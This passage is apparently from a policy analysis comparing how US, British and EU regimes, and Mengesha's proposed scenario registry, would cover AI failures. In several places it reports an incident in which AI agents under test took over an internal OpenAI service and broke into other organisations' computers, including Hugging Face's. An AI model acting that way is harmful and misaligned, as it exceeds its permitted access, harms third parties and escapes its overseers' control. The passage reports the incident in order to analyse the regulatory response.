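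Large AI companies may have this duty even without designation, though Americans for Responsible Innovation presents it as a result of designation. The draft rules cover any company in an existing sector that is too big to count as a small business, and a company that sells access to a model arguably belongs to the information technology sector. Mondaq warns that the boundaries between sectors are unclear and that a company that wrongly assumes it is exempt may face penalties. A new sector for AI might therefore mainly remove doubt about whether these companies are covered.

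The attack on Hugging Face gives some idea of what the reports would achieve. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after locking the agents out, so a 72-hour limit would hardly have changed its timing. OpenAI couldn't have reported its part until it knew about it. OpenAI might have helped other companies running similar tests more by reporting earlier, when its staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, but it is much less clear whether a company must report what its own agents do on its own machines.

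*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, published in October 2024 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that companies had well-established channels for sharing information about cyberattacks but none for AI, and that nobody had settled what counts as an AI incident or when one is serious enough to report. The hospital's misread dates would almost certainly not count under the 2022 law, because nobody broke into anything. Yet a report from the first hospital to notice could have warned every other customer using the same model.

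### Agency rivalry, weak sectors and paperwork

Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, predicts that agencies would fight over which of them leads the sector. The Departments of Commerce and the Treasury have had more prominent roles in AI policy under Trump than CISA has. Hayden told CyberScoop that the attempt to give space its own sector had the same problem, because every agency had to agree on one lead agency before anyone could finish the documents.

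Events since August support him. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that public discussion of the administration's new AI task force had left out CISA. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

CISA is also weaker than it was. McKay (2026), in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA*, says it has lost roughly a third of its workforce under Trump and cut back its help to operators. Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at the software company Palantir, to run the agency. Montgomery (2026), in testimony to a House subcommittee in April, blamed the administration for closing bodies through which government and industry worked together, and Congress for letting unrelated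 disputes block cybersecurity laws. A designation that promises free help is less useful if the agency has fewer people to give it. The American Security Project recognises this and asks for more money and staff for CISA in its proposal.

Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the sixteen existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling a new one to work like the others would be poor guidance. He still expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive critical infrastructure status eventually. But he objects to the idea that joining the list guarantees a well-run sector, which the record of the existing sectors doesn't support.

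Companies mostly worry about the paperwork of reporting incidents. CISA estimated that its reporting rules would cover more than 300,000 organisations, some of which already report the same incidents to other regulators. If each had one reportable incident every ten years, CISA would receive about 80 reports a day. AI companies would add very little to that total, and a company that can train a leading model has the resources to file reports. The burden would be more serious for small firms that adapt open models, if the sector were defined broadly enough to include them.

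Another concern is that companies would do only what the rules required. Travis Rosiek, who wrote the SC Media commentary in favour of designation, calls this a "compliance ceiling" and would prefer flexible targets for how quickly organisations recover. He works for Rubrik, which sells data recovery products and could benefit from such targets, but checklists do go out of date quickly when companies replace their models every few months.

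### ANCHOR-CI and CISA's own view

The government has meanwhile created a way to include AI companies without creating a new sector. On 1 July 2026 it announced ANCHOR-CI, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. It follows a partnership council that the Trump administration scrapped in 2025. According to CyberScoop, CISA manages the programme and appoints members from industry, trade associations, and state and local governments. Some of its councils represent the existing sectors, and others cover particular industries, regions or threats that affect several sectors. Key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws, which should make companies more willing to admit weaknesses but will make it harder for outsiders to judge what the councils achieve.

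Hayden says that the programme lets CISA quickly call meetings about a new threat and lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore place OpenAI in the information technology sector without waiting for a presidential memorandum. This would bring the company into the discussions and be much easier politically than creating a new sector, but it wouldn't settle which agency is responsible for AI.

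ANCHOR-CI can't set rules, either. It is an advisory body that makes recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security (Rural Health Information Hub, *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience*, 2026). Its authority lasts two years unless the Secretary extends it (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2026). Kolasky thinks it is too early to know whether it will work better than the system it replaced.

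Large companies also run their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which announced in November that it had members from twelve of the sixteen sectors, including information technology. Its statement, carried in Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*, recommends careful testing and releasing changes in stages, which companies can do without a federal designation.

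Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, doesn't think AI itself is critical infrastructure. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, he says that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", citing data centres and communications, but describes AI as derived from them. He also wants CISA to focus less on whole sectors and more on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm, such as a power grid connection or a health care database.

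His approach suits outages, because losing a booking service disrupts a hospital in the same way whether a model or a cable failed. It also avoids declaring an entire industry vital when most of its products aren't. But it doesn't obviously cover a flaw that many organisations share. If a thousand hospitals use one model to read patients' messages, the model may not be a crown jewel at any of them, although its mistakes affect all of them at once.

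CISA's new strategy gives the agency the job of leading national work on securing new technologies, including "superintelligence", according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026). The government can also act on AI models directly, even if they don't have critical infrastructure status. Trump's executive order of 2 June asks developers to submit advanced models for federal testing up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. The testing is voluntary, but ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5.

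CISA gave the existing sectors' lead agencies a template for their AI risk assessments, but GAO found that it still didn't fully explain how to estimate the likelihood of a risk. A new lead agency for AI would also have difficulty estimating likelihood, because most of the failure data it would need doesn't exist.

### Britain's status for data centres

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation covers the buildings but not the AI models that run in them. The government set up a team of officials to watch for threats to data centres, and promised operators priority access to the security agencies and help coordinating with the emergency services. As in the United States, this was mainly a promise of government attention, and it placed no new legal duties on the operators.

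The government then proposed duties in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in Parliament in November 2025. The Bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons in January 2026. As introduced, it covers data centres with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for its own use. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, notify the regulator within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ministers would have to supply much of the detail in later regulations, so the duties couldn't all begin as soon as the Bill became law.

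The capacity threshold avoids the American difficulty with the word "AI". A site of 85 megawatts, the size of the largest that disconnected from Virginia's grid in 2024, would be far above the threshold whatever its servers were running. The Bill also lets regulators designate critical suppliers to essential services, which could in principle include a company that provides a model to hospitals. The supplier would then have to protect its service against disruption, but that duty falls far short of having to show that the model reads dates correctly.

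### The EU's four laws

The European Union has no single critical infrastructure status that AI could acquire. Several laws cover the matter instead, and most of them could affect the same hospital.

NIS2, a cybersecurity directive from 2022, covers data centre and cloud companies along with energy, transport, water and health care. They must prepare for accidents as well as attacks, and they have the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines for reporting significant incidents as in the British Bill. A complete outage of a cloud service lasting more than half an hour generally counts as a significant incident, even if no attacker was involved. The largest companies risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many missed the deadline.

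A hosted model arguably counts as a cloud service under NIS2, because customers use it over the internet on shared computers. An open-weight model that a hospital downloads is not a cloud service, though the hospital has its own duties. The directive is well suited to outages but poorly suited to models that keep responding promptly with wrong answers.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how they would leave the important ones. European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, based partly on how many firms depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. They then inspect it directly. Their first list, in November 2025, named nineteen companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google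 and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

DORA is the law that comes closest to addressing the problem of the two hospitals that share one reliable supplier, because it takes into account what would happen if all of a supplier's customers failed together. But it covers only finance, so if every hospital in a country moved to the same model, nobody would have a reason under DORA to inspect the supplier.

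The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider must assess the risks, test the system for accuracy, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

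The term "safety component" may leave out some of the most important systems. The Act's definition includes a part whose failure would endanger people or property. But the explanatory text at the front of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it without being necessary for it to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. A model that runs the pumps is more dangerous than one that only monitors the pressure, yet its owner could argue that it is an ordinary control system, not a safety component. Tools used solely for cybersecurity are also excluded. Self-driving cars mostly come under the EU's rules for approving vehicles, so the road traffic category wouldn't have covered the robotaxi jams. The hospital's drug pumps come under the rules for medical devices.

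The Act regulates models separately, whatever they are used for. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. This is closer to treating the model as infrastructure than anything in American law. However, the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would probably not have covered the test behind the attack on Hugging Face.

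The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and explicitly includes AI. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it. The old rules still govern earlier products. For compensation under the directive, it therefore doesn't matter whether Manheim is right that a trained model isn't software.

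Suppose the hospital's drug pump gives a patient an overdose because of its model. The patient can claim from the pump's manufacturer and from the company that supplied the model as a component, without proving that either was careless. The patient still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. This could be nearly impossible with a large model, so a court may order the company to disclose evidence. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the patient shows that it was likely. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault introduced by an update.

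Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A bank that loses a day's business in a cloud outage cannot claim, nor can a hospital whose clerks spend a week correcting appointments. The directive exempts free open-source software published outside a commercial activity. It also provides no fund for a disaster that bankrupts the manufacturer, whereas the American nuclear industry has a shared liability pool.

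### Which failures each regime reaches

The regimes cover the main routes by which AI failures can spread very unevenly.

| Route | American designation | British status and Bill | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres drop off the grid together | Coordination only; grid rules set the limits | Coordination and site security; grid rules set the limits | NIS2 covers the site's systems; grid rules set the limits |
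| A cloud or data centre fails | Help with recovery, and reports of cyber incidents | Help with recovery, plus duties and reports under the Bill | NIS2 duties and reports; DORA for suppliers to finance |
| Many customers share a model's mistake | Mostly missed | Mostly missed | Partly reached by the AI Act's duties for the most capable models, and by liability after an injury |
| AI moves physical equipment | Left to the regulators of each sector | Left to the regulators of each sector | The AI Act for safety components from December 2027, and rules for particular products |
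| Agents break into other computers | The victim may have to report | The victim may have to report | The victim may have to report; testing before release is largely exempt |

All three regimes deal better with a service that goes down than with one that keeps running and does harm. European law goes furthest in addressing a model's mistakes, but through the AI Act and product liability rather than infrastructure status.

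The regimes also impose most duties on each organisation separately. The July attack involved OpenAI, Hugging Face and the owners of other computers, and each could have met its own reporting deadline without knowing what the others were doing.

### Mengesha's plan for coordinated response

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies explain what the companies will test and when they will hold a model back, but neglect what several companies and governments should do together once prevention has failed. Mengesha points out that even measures that work 99% of the time will sometimes fail, but does not call for less prevention.

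Mengesha attributes the neglect to incentives. A company that prepares for a crisis bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit, so each company does too little. Companies also like to keep their intentions vague, because a published commitment limits what they can do later. Uncertainty makes cooperation harder too. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to prevent a simulated climate disaster. When they didn't know how much would be enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI companies are in a similar position, since nobody knows at what point a model becomes too dangerous.

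Mengesha would borrow from three older fields. American critical infrastructure policy provides lead agencies that bring companies together before a crisis. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, even while the facts are uncertain. The nuclear industry rates incidents on a common scale from 0 to 7, so an official in another country can tell at once roughly how serious an event is. Three Mile Island was a 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were 7s. Mengesha admits that AI incidents are harder to classify. For instance, there is no agreed rating for a model that copies itself to an outside computer and then does nothing.

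His main proposal is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a list of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant crisis, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For example, if two hospitals planned to switch to the same backup supplier, it could warn them that the supplier could serve only one.

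A central registry would let each organisation file its plans once instead of negotiating with every other organisation. Fifty organisations comparing plans in pairs would need 1,225 separate conversations (50 × 49 / 2). The authority could keep the plans confidential, because they would also help an attacker.

To give companies a reason to write good plans and follow them, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation, access to public computing power or a better chance of government contracts. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. But the bond would give them a reason to set the trigger very high or describe it vaguely. The authority would therefore have to judge the quality of each plan as well as whether the company had followed it, which requires the kind of expert staff that CISA has been losing.

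A registry could have helped in the days after Hugging Face noticed the attack in July. With a plan, Hugging Face might have known whom to call at each AI company and been able to use the leading models without the limits that drove it to Chinese ones. Neither would have helped in the days before, when OpenAI had ignored or misread its own alerts. Mengesha accepts that responding at all requires monitoring.

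The registry also wouldn't need critical infrastructure status, although a lead agency would be well suited to run it. Mengesha thinks openness about plans might improve coordination a good deal even without legal commitments. The registry is therefore one of the easier proposals to try, and a government could begin with a single scenario, such as one company's agents appearing on another company's machines.
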